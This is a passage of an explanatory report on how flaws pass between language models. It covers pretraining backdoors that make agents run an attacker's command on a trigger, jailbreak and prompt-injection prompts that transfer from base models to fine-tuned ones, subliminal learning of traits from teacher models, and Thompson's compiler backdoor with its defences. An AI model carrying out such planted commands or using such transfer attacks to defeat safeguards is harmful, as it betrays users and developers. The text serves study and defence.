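Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviour survives all this, and they considered earlier findings inconclusive. They did teach an open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, which at first worked almost every time. As they pretrained the model further on clean text, the trigger slowly became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the data. With only three mixtures to compare, they did not try to derive a rule.

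In another experiment, the planted behaviour seemed to disappear after further training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, and that its trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time when 2 percent of the examples were harmful. They then gave a model with 1.7 billion weights clean preference training. Afterwards, a grading model scored the trained model's answers about the same with and without the trigger, and the paper concludes that the training had deactivated the backdoor.

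Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted their flaw earlier, in the pretraining data, and it often survived later training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which they had planted. Three later stages of training, all on clean data, then turned each model into an agent that could carry out tasks on a computer. The flaw was a hidden behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string of symbols.

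The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once. After all the training, the most effective version of the attack succeeded on these shares of prompts:

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

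The 92.7 percent does not mean that the largest agent obeyed the attacker nine times out of ten. If every attempt had an 8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

Still, an attacker may need only one success, and a popular agent would meet the trigger many times.

The later stages of post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the attack with the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.0 percent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent.

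The attack had rarely worked before fine-tuning, however, because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A company that tested only the base model could therefore miss a flaw that appeared after fine-tuning. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the flaw either, since the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent on a set of general tests and the clean model scored 58.3 percent. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts.

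The results on preference training conflict, possibly because one team planted the flaw during fine-tuning and the other during pretraining. The teams also planted different behaviours and measured them differently. A comparison of overall scores could miss a behaviour that appears in a few percent of answers, but 32 attempts per prompt would probably reveal it.

Hu and colleagues also planted more text than the earlier gibberish experiment did. Their main runs used 100 million planted tokens, about 240 times as many as that experiment's 250 documents contained. But the attack on their largest model still sometimes worked when they reduced the planted text to 0.0005 percent of the training data, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in those documents. They trained each of the models with less planted text only once, so chance could have affected the results.

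The attack worked better on larger models in all of Hu and colleagues' tests. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. If the trend continues beyond 4 billion weights, the leading commercial models could be more vulnerable. But their developers also use more post-training and may inspect their data more carefully, so these experiments don't show how often the attack would succeed on those models.

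### The search for real cases

Researchers planted all the flaws in these experiments themselves. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of earlier tampering in two image datasets, by searching for pictures that had changed after a web address changed owners. In the first dataset, one address fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In the second, LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the addresses, including those with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

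That search covered only one kind of attack and used data from 2022, so it provides little evidence about text datasets or later attacks. There may be no public case of a planted data flaw that spread through many deployed models. As with software backdoors, the lack of a public case would be weak evidence that nobody has planted one, especially since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

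Thiel could search LAION-5B because child protection organizations had already listed many of the images. An investigator looking for a planted trigger has no such list and may not know what the trigger does. Even if she found the trigger, she could not tell which other models to check unless their developers had recorded their training datasets.

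## Attack prompts that transfer between related models

Related models can share a weakness even if nobody has tampered with their training data. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the training leaves gaps. An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a model break its rules or fail. Researchers call it a jailbreak if it gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. An adversarial prompt transfers if it was built on one model and also works on another.

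The firm behind the bicycle shop's assistant may keep its fine-tuned weights secret, but an attacker who knows which base model the firm used could download that model, prepare a prompt on it and send the prompt to the assistant. Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) point out in *One Leak Away* that companies often advertise their base model, and cite tests that identify it more than 90 percent of the time from a model's answers alone.

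### Why fine-tuning may leave a weakness in place

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its internal representation of the text is a long list of numbers for every token. Texts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Its decision to refuse a request depends partly on how closely the lists resemble those of requests it learned to refuse, and a successful jailbreak reduces that resemblance.

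Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand questions about brake pads changes its weights only modestly. The training teaches the model about bicycles but is unlikely to change much about which requests it treats as harmful. A prompt that gets the base model to answer a harmful request may therefore work on the fine-tuned model too. But some prompts depend on the exact weights, and even a small change could stop them from working. Researchers have to measure how often each happens.

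Tan and colleagues define the transfer success rate as

transfer success rate = prompts that work on both models ÷ all prompts tried

Suppose an attacker builds 100 prompts on a base model, and 60 of them work on it. Of those 60, 30 also work on the shop's assistant. Another 5 work only on the assistant and do not count. The transfer success rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30 percent. Some other studies divide by the number of prompts that worked on the base model, which here would give 30 ÷ 60, or 50 percent.

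### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Tan and colleagues started with eight open chat models that already had safety training. They fine-tuned each one separately on five harmless datasets of general instructions, programming or mathematics. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests when the researchers asked them directly. The researchers then used a standard attack method on 100 harmful requests, with these results (in percent):

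| Base model | Worked on the base | Also worked on its fine-tuned versions | Success when built on the fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 |

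The third column gives the transfer success rate, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions. If the second and third columns describe the same prompts, between 36 and 56 percent of the prompts that defeated a base model also defeated its fine-tuned versions. The last column shows that fine-tuning did not make the models harder to attack, since prompts built directly on the fine-tuned versions worked on them about as often as prompts built on the base model worked on the base model. The prompts that failed to transfer apparently depended on details of the base model that fine-tuning changed.

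Prompts from a model's own base transferred best, and prompts from unrelated bases were substantially less effective. One of the comparison attacks used prompts built on Llama 2 7B and on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama. These prompts succeeded 40.2 percent of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B but only 0.6 percent of the time on those fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, a contrast Tan and colleagues do not discuss. The two Llama 2 models come from the same company and have the same tokenizer and similar training data, but they do not share weights. The larger model is harder to attack in general, but not by enough to explain the gap, so shared weights seem to matter here. However, this is only one pair of models, and the same prompts succeeded more often on relatives of DeepSeek (19.0 percent) and Baichuan2 (21.8 percent), which come from other companies, than on relatives of Llama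 2 13B.

Knowing the right base model helped less with a stronger attack that the researchers designed themselves. When the prompts were built on the target's own base, this attack succeeded between 62.6 and 89.0 percent of the time. Prompts built on the wrong base often still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, and those built on Qwen 7B worked better on a version of DeepSeek than on a version of Qwen.

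The same attack worked on models that developers had adapted in other ways. Storing the weights with fewer digits made little difference. Preference training on top of fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the base model. The main tests used light fine-tuning, with a single pass through each dataset. For one model, the researchers varied the number of passes and the size of the changes and found similar rates. For models with 70 billion weights, they tested only LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result.

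### Predicting transfer, and a proposed defence

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the base model's internal representation of a prompt can be used to predict if the prompt will transfer. They trained a simple classifier on the lists of numbers that each prompt produced in the base model, labeled by whether the prompt also worked on four of the fine-tuned versions, and tested it on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75 percent of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer on, even when the fifth version was the only one trained on mathematics.

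The strength of this result depends on what share of the test prompts transferred. Only about a quarter of all prompts transferred from this base, so on an unselected set, always predicting failure would also be right about 75 percent of the time. In a companion test, the researchers used equal numbers of successes and failures. If they did the same here, guessing would be right only half the time, and the result would show that the base model's representation contains useful information about transfer.

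As a defence, they propose that a company secretly alter its copy of the base model before fine-tuning it. The company reorders some internal units and rescales some weights in pairs so that the changes cancel out. The altered copy gives exactly the same answers as the original, but many of its internal numbers are different. In tests on four base models, this cut the success rate of their own attack from 67.2–89.0 percent to 18.2–31.2 percent, with no noticeable loss of ordinary ability. Against existing defences, the attack still succeeded at least 47.4 percent of the time.

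Why the defence works so well is unclear. The altered copy gives the same answers as the public base, so any prompt that defeats one also defeats the other, and all the protection must arise during later fine-tuning. Reordering the units should not matter, since training treats them all alike. Rescaling can change how strongly each training step affects the model, but a drop of some 40 to 60 points after such light fine-tuning is surprising, and someone else should try to reproduce it. A company that has already fine-tuned its model would also have to start again from an altered copy, whereas it can usually patch a software library without rebuilding its product.

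### Similar representations without shared weights

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how well jailbreaks transfer between two models depending on how similar their internal representations are, whether or not one model descends from the other. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights, which makes 380 pairs of source and target models. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs.

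To measure similarity, they used 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in each model, meaning the other instructions with the most similar internal representations. The similarity of two models is

similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either

Suppose we look at only three neighbours of "How do I fix a flat tyre?" In both models, these include a question about inner tubes and one about pumps. The third is about brakes in one model and cars in the other. The models share two of the four different neighbours, a similarity of 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. With 100 neighbours out of 10,000 instructions, two models that arranged the instructions at random would share about one neighbour per instruction, a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours out of 100.

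In this part of the study, they measured transfer by how well an input's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second, rather than by a success rate. An input's strength was the average score of the first model's ten answers to it. The measure is the probability that an input that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than an input that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

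Very similar models never showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for attacks to carry over, but it isn't necessary. Some strategies may work well on nearly every model, so their strength on one model would predict their strength on another even if the two models' representations had little in common. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six models were that large, and they form just 15 pairs, three of which consist of two Llama models.

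The researchers then made some models more similar on purpose. They trained a student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without asking the teacher anything harmful. In one of the three pairs, the teacher was a Gemma model and the student a Qwen model, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. That is an increase from roughly 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to 59. In all three pairs, strong attacks on the student transferred better to the teacher after this training, although the two had no weights in common. (Distillation may also pass on hidden traits of the teacher.)

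This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of the 20 models, but it has another possible explanation. The researchers also trained each student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safety training. If this made the student harder to attack, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong, and those might work better on any model. Training a second student only on the refusals would show how much of the improvement came from the teacher's answers.

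### Transfer within commercial families

Models from one company often share data, tokenizers and safety training even when each has its own weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested transfer between models using prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads while working, such as an email or web page. Prompts built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, succeeded on it 61.3 percent of the time when tailored to one task and 47.5 percent when meant for many. The same prompts had success rates of 24.7 and 36.0 percent on the larger Qwen3-32B, and below 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Qwen models differ too much in size for one to be a direct copy of the other's weights, so shared data and methods may have been enough for substantial transfer in this case.

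*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also found better transfer within families, but it tested a trained attacker model that holds a conversation with its target, not a fixed prompt. An attacker trained against a small Qwen2.5 model succeeded against that model 87.84 percent of the time, compared with 64.15 percent against a much larger Qwen2.5 model and 45.28 percent against a Llama model. An attacker trained against Google's open Gemma 3 succeeded 70.23 percent of the time against Google's private Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure alone doesn't show that the family connection helped, because Gemini might be just as vulnerable to an attacker trained against an unrelated model.

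Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that whether an attack transferred often depended more on the target model's resistance than on its family. They took 2,679 prompt injections that had succeeded in a public competition and reran them on 15 models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models.

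There was slight evidence that attacks transfer better within a model family. Apart from attacks that had originally defeated Claude Opus 4.5 itself, only those that had originally defeated Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on it more than 10 percent of the time. But attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same family, succeeded no more than 10 percent of the time. Google's models also differed, with 45 percent of all the attacks succeeding on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. Contestants could adapt a successful attack for another model, which may have made the prompts more transferable than usual. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally defeated, so failure on another model does not always mean that an attack doesn't transfer.

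### Failures to transfer

Attacks with images have produced some of the clearest negative results. Angell and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schaeffer and others that failed to find image jailbreaks that transferred between vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found that transfer depended on how closely the models were related. The paper tested disruptive pictures placed in view of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. With the most effective pictures built on OpenVLA's direct ancestor, the robot completed only 33.2 percent of its tasks. It completed 43.8 percent with pictures built on a model that shared OpenVLA's language component but had a different vision component. Pictures built on a model that shared neither component were little more disruptive than random ones. Sharing the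 vision component plausibly matters because the attack comes through the camera.

Text prompts can also fail to transfer between closely related models. In *Snare* (2026), prompts that worked on a base model failed every time on versions adapted with LoRA, but Tan and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded 52 to 85 percent of the time on LoRA models. The results probably differ because the adapted models in *Snare* had been trained to resist such attacks, while those of Tan and colleagues had been trained on ordinary tasks.

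*Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows a similar difference among versions of a released model called Laya. Attacks succeeded 55.8 percent of the time on the original and 31.2 percent on one fine-tuned copy, but their ranking by success rate was nearly the same on both, with a correlation of 0.95. An attacker who knew the original could therefore still have picked the best attacks for that copy. On another version, whose training data included injection examples, attacks succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time.

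Low transfer rates to commercial models may have causes other than safety training. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts from a Qwen2.5 model transferred best to Qwen3.5-9B and much less often to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper lists Claude's size, safety training and external filters as possible causes. A filter could block a prompt that would have worked on the model alone, so the low rate doesn't show that the weakness is missing from the model's weights.

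*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some prompts worked for many requests and others for hardly any, and that some requests were easier to get answered. A study that selects its strongest prompts will therefore report more transfer than one that counts every attempt.

The figures also depend on the judge that decides whether an attack worked, which is usually another AI model. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges overestimated transfer because they often counted any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful. The number of attempts also matters, as it did in Hu and colleagues' backdoor tests. A study that counts the best of ten answers can report far more success than one that collects a single answer.

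### What shared weights add

Shared weights probably make transfer more likely. Prompts from a model's own base worked better than prompts from unrelated bases, and the robot model's direct ancestor produced the most effective pictures. But a fine-tuned model usually shares its base's training data, tokenizer and safety training as well as its weights, while an unrelated model may share none of these, so comparing the two can't show which of them made the difference. Results for models of different sizes within a family are mixed, with almost no transfer from Llama 2 7B to the relatives of Llama 2 13B but a good deal between Qwen3 models. The student models in Angell and colleagues' study also became better sources of attacks without receiving any of the teacher's weights.

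Researchers could separate these influences by training two base models, A and B, on the same text with the same tokenizer and safety training, but from different random starting weights. They would train a third model, C, with different data and methods. They would then fine-tune all three on the same questions about bicycles, build attack prompts using only base A, and try them on the fine-tuned models. If the prompts succeeded 30 percent of the time on A's version, 18 percent on B's and 5 percent on C's, shared weights would add 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points, and shared data and methods would add 18 − 5 = 13.

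They would need to repeat this with several random starts, and to attack each fine-tuned model directly as well, because prompts can transfer to a model that is easy to attack even if it is not a close relative. Small models would make the experiment affordable, since Souly and colleagues trained 72 from scratch for their work on poisoned data. If the rate for B were almost as high as for A, switching to a separately trained base built from the same data and methods would give a company little protection.

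## Thompson's compiler attack and flaws passed from teacher to student

A teacher model can pass a trait to its student through training data that shows no sign of the trait. Programmers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s, when Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, planted a backdoor that left no trace in any source code.

### A backdoor that copies itself

Programmers write source code, which processors cannot run. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, a file of machine code that a processor can run. The compiler must itself be compiled, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler.

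Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture he had given the year before, explains the attack in three stages. He starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The trick also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again. Thompson points out that a program that copies itself can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too. If both halves of the line began with "Buy milk.", every copy would include those words.

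The next stage concerns the compiler for the programming language C, which is itself written in C. C programmers write \n for a new line, and Thompson wanted to add \v for a vertical tab. The existing compiler rejected any source code containing \v, including the compiler's own new source code. So he first wrote 11, the standard code for a vertical tab, in the compiler's source code, then compiled it and installed the result. He could then replace the 11 with \v. The number no longer appeared in the source code, but every new compiler got it from the one before.

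In the last stage, Thompson added code that recognized login, the Unix program that checks passwords, and made the translated version accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this. He therefore added more code, which recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions. After compiling this version once, he could delete the additions:

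| Source code | Compiler used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, with both additions | Clean | Compiler with the backdoor |
| Compiler, additions deleted | With the backdoor | Compiler with the backdoor |
| Login program, never altered | With the backdoor | Login program that accepts the extra password |

A reviewer could read every line of the compiler's and login program's source code and find nothing, because both are clean. Recompiling them from that source would not help, because it would require using the bad compiler. Thompson warned that attackers could hide the same trick at lower levels, even in a processor's built-in instructions, where it would be harder to find.

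For *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated Unix machine. The code has only 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. Thompson had tried it on colleagues in the 1970s, when another group at Bell Labs copied the bad compiler and the group's login program acquired the backdoor. The group noticed that the compiler's binary grew each time it compiled itself, a clue they could not have found in the source code. It grew because Thompson had made a mistake that added a byte to a piece of stored text each time. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism but, according to Thompson, never found out what it was.

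### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, is the standard reference for a test that does not depend on such a mistake. As Cox explains it, the tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code and an independent compiler from somewhere else. The test has four steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result is a bridge compiler.
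2. Compile the same source code with the bridge compiler, and call the result X.
3. Compile the same source code with the suspect compiler, and call the result Y.
4. Compare X and Y bit by bit.

The bridge compiler and the suspect compiler are different files because different compilers produced them. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, both do what the source code specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and X and Y should match. If the suspect contains Thompson's backdoor, it will insert the backdoor into Y. X will not contain it, because the suspect was not used to make the bridge compiler, so X and Y will differ.

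If X and Y match, either both compilers are clean or both have the same backdoor, and a shared backdoor is unlikely if different people wrote them. The independent compiler therefore doesn't have to be fully trusted. It can also be slow and crude, and small enough for someone to check by hand. But a match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. A backdoor written openly into that source code would appear in both X and Y. Tampering with the processor or with the program that compares the files could also hide a difference.

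The test also needs reproducible builds, meaning the same source code must always produce exactly the same binary. Many compilers prevent this by recording the time, the folder or the user's name in the binary. Two of Cox's backdoored compilers differed in six bytes because he had given their source files different names. Reproducible builds also let an outsider check a distributed binary without a second compiler, by rebuilding the program from its published source code and comparing the results. The developers of the Go language checked one version of Ubuntu's copy of their tools this way, without using Ubuntu. Cox complains that almost nobody makes such checks.

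Another defence is to start with a program so small that a person can read its machine code. Programmers use it to build a slightly more capable translator, and repeat the process until they have a full compiler, so no binary of unknown origin enters the chain. Go does something similar on a larger scale. Each version of its compiler is built with an earlier one, going back to Go 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that this leaves no place to conceal a self-copying backdoor. But the first step still relies on a C compiler, which somebody also has to check.

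### Which checks would have exposed xz

Wheeler's test would have missed the xz backdoor because the compilers had not been tampered with. The backdoor came from the altered release archive, so building xz with compilers bootstrapped from a readable seed would not have kept it out.

An ordinary reproducible build would also have missed the xz backdoor. Debian and an outside checker would both have started from the same archive and followed the same packaging steps, so they would have produced identical libraries, both containing the backdoor.

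A checker could have found the altered script by applying the same idea one step earlier, making a fresh release archive from the public repository and comparing it with the one Jia Tan published. The checker would have needed the same versions of the tools that generate an archive's extra build scripts, or the malicious line would have been one difference among many harmless ones. If Jia Tan had risked putting the trigger in the repository too, the two archives would have matched.

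### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning, in a study that *Nature* published in 2026. They told a version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait, then used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent without the training.

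Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers. Teachers trained to behave badly produced students that sometimes called for violence or crime, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Some traits passed through computer code and written reasoning too.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment. They used open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues used. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. They trained control students the same way on numbers from a model without the preference, so any difference had to come from the teacher's instruction rather than from training on numbers in general.

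The effect appeared again and was sometimes very large. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, while the control student named him in about 0.06 percent. But Qwen students became less likely to name some of their teachers' favourite animals, including elephants, dogs and tigers. Mistral's Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though generally more weakly than numbers did.

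### Why the student needs a similar starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect, and a model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates the idea. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model outputs a + b, and its preference for owls equals b. Raising b to 1 creates a teacher that outputs 1 and has an owl preference of 1.

A student with the original weights is then trained to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises them equally, to 0.5 each. The student writes the right number and has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls, although nobody trained it on owls. In a student from a different base, whose liking for owls is a − b, the same training would leave that liking at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

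The theorem applies to networks of any size, but only if the teacher and student start from the same or nearly the same weights, and it covers only a single small training step on the teacher's outputs. If those outputs reveal the teacher's change at all, that step moves the student's weights partly in the same direction. Real students take many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing about the later ones, and that a student may recover a smaller fraction of the change if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the shared direction persisted and helped to transmit the trait in small networks that read handwritten digits, which are much simpler than language models.

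Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal representation of a text to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that telling a teacher to love an animal had much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learned a similar vector from the numbers the teacher wrote. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

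This explanation accounts for some of the failures. Blank and colleagues calculated a vector for each of 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to Qwen did not make the model favour the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either. The vector also changes which numbers a model writes, in ways specific to that model, so a student from another base would have trouble recovering it. The researchers checked this by adding Qwen's and OLMo's own vectors to each model and measuring how well the model then predicted text from teachers with the same trait. The vectors helped most reliably with text from the same model, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Removing the vector from a trained student eliminated only part of the preference, so the researchers do not claim that it explains everything.

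### Exceptions to the same-base rule

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with independent random starting weights. Later in 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used small open models that came in several versions, some with different random starting weights and some with the pretraining text in a different order. They counted a transfer as successful if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any of the control students did. Except in the last row, these results are for Pythia models:

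| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

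The lower rows show more successes than chance alone would explain. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs succeeded, while the researchers' chance model would produce more than 586 successes only one time in twenty. But the typical rise was tiny, and the medians include only successful runs. A few runs had much larger rises, including one of 61.1 points between models that differed in both respects. Earlier studies may have found no transfer between different base models because they had fewer runs to detect such small effects, though their models were also larger and already trained as assistants.

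Researchers also disagree about which kinds of fine-tuning can pass on a trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small LoRA addition. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all 160 million weights of a Pythia model. Even if the effect were limited to LoRA in larger models, it would still matter, because commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA.

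The trait can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the student mentioned a wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual system prompt. Someone who tested the student only with the usual prompt would have missed the trait.

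Most of this evidence concerns simple preferences, and according to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues call for research on more complex traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transmitted backdoors this way, which makes the effect more like Thompson's attack.

### How far the comparison with Thompson holds

Both effects are hidden from a reviewer, who sees clean source code in Thompson's attack and lists of numbers in the student's training data. A classifier trained by Van der Weijden and colleagues could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from control numbers. Given one list of each kind, it would rank the teacher's list higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

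Unlike Thompson's clean source code, however, the data carried a statistical trace of the trait, at least in Pythia models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher wrote each number, then filled an untrained model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. These artificial lists still transmitted between 40 and 92 percent of the preference in three Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 percent in OLMo models. An inspector with clean lists from the same base model might detect the trace by comparing thousands of lists, even if no single list looked suspicious, but she still would not know which preference it carried.

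Thompson's backdoor also reproduced itself without loss, and a later compiler was just as dangerous as the first. The subliminal learning experiments described here trained students directly from an altered teacher and did not use those students to teach others, so they do not show that a trait survives several generations. If every student acquired half of its teacher's extra preference, the fifth student would have

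0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent of the original. Some fading seems likely, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with stronger preferences usually transmitted more. But they also found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately, so a simple halving could be misleading. Thompson wrote code whose purpose was to recognize the next compiler and infect it. A list of numbers contains no such instruction, and the trait can spread further only if a developer uses the student to teach another model.

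Starting the student from a different base model than the teacher's gives some of the protection that an independent compiler gives. It greatly weakens the effect in most of these experiments, so a developer who is free to choose could use a teacher and student from unrelated families. This protects only against the hidden signal, and visible errors in the teacher's answers would still reach the student. The new base may also have flaws of its own.

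Changing the data may also help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling a teacher's numbers or paraphrasing its text destroyed the signal. But shuffling leaves the number frequencies unchanged, so the Pythia results are a reason not to rely on it.

### A version of Wheeler's test for models

In Wheeler's test, a tester can check for an exact match because the source code specifies what a compiler should do, but no comparable text exists for a language model. Two base models trained on the same data from different random starting weights will answer some questions differently even if both are sound, so a tester would have to compare how often they give certain answers.

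Suppose the firm behind the bicycle shop's assistant buys a dataset written by a model built on base A, and suspects a hidden preference. It could fine-tune base A and an unrelated base B on the dataset. It would also fine-tune a copy of each on clean data, written for the same task by an unaltered version of A. If the share of answers naming one brand of brake pad were 60 percent for A with the suspect data and 12 percent with the clean data, the rise would be 48 points. If the shares for B were 14 and 12 percent, the rise would be 2 points. The difference is

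(60 − 12) − (14 − 12) = 46 percentage points

Advertising in plain sight would probably have influenced both bases, so a gap this large would suggest a signal that works mainly on A.

A small gap would be weaker evidence than a match in Wheeler's test. The firm might have asked about the wrong brand, or used a system prompt under which the trait does not appear. Base A might also resist subliminal learning in general, as Ministral seems to, so the firm should first check that A can acquire a known preference from a teacher of its own. If the dataset's seller had misstated which base the teacher came from, A and B might both fail to react.

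Tang and colleagues have already made the main comparison. They trained students on teachers' numbers, using the teacher's own base model for some students and other base models for others, with matching controls. But they knew which preference they had planted and wanted to explain how it spread. Screening an unfamiliar dataset is harder, because the firm in the example would have to guess that the trait concerned brake pads.

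Two newer methods are meant to remove the guesswork. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to find traits in a dataset without knowing in advance what they are. It also shows that preferences for animals can pass from teacher to student through eight more kinds of task. When the task was writing summaries, the preference for whales reached nearly 100 percent, while the preference for giraffes did not pass at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights, without using the training data. A firm could use that method on a model it trained itself, but not on one it could reach only through an online service.

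## Bills of materials for tracing inherited flaws

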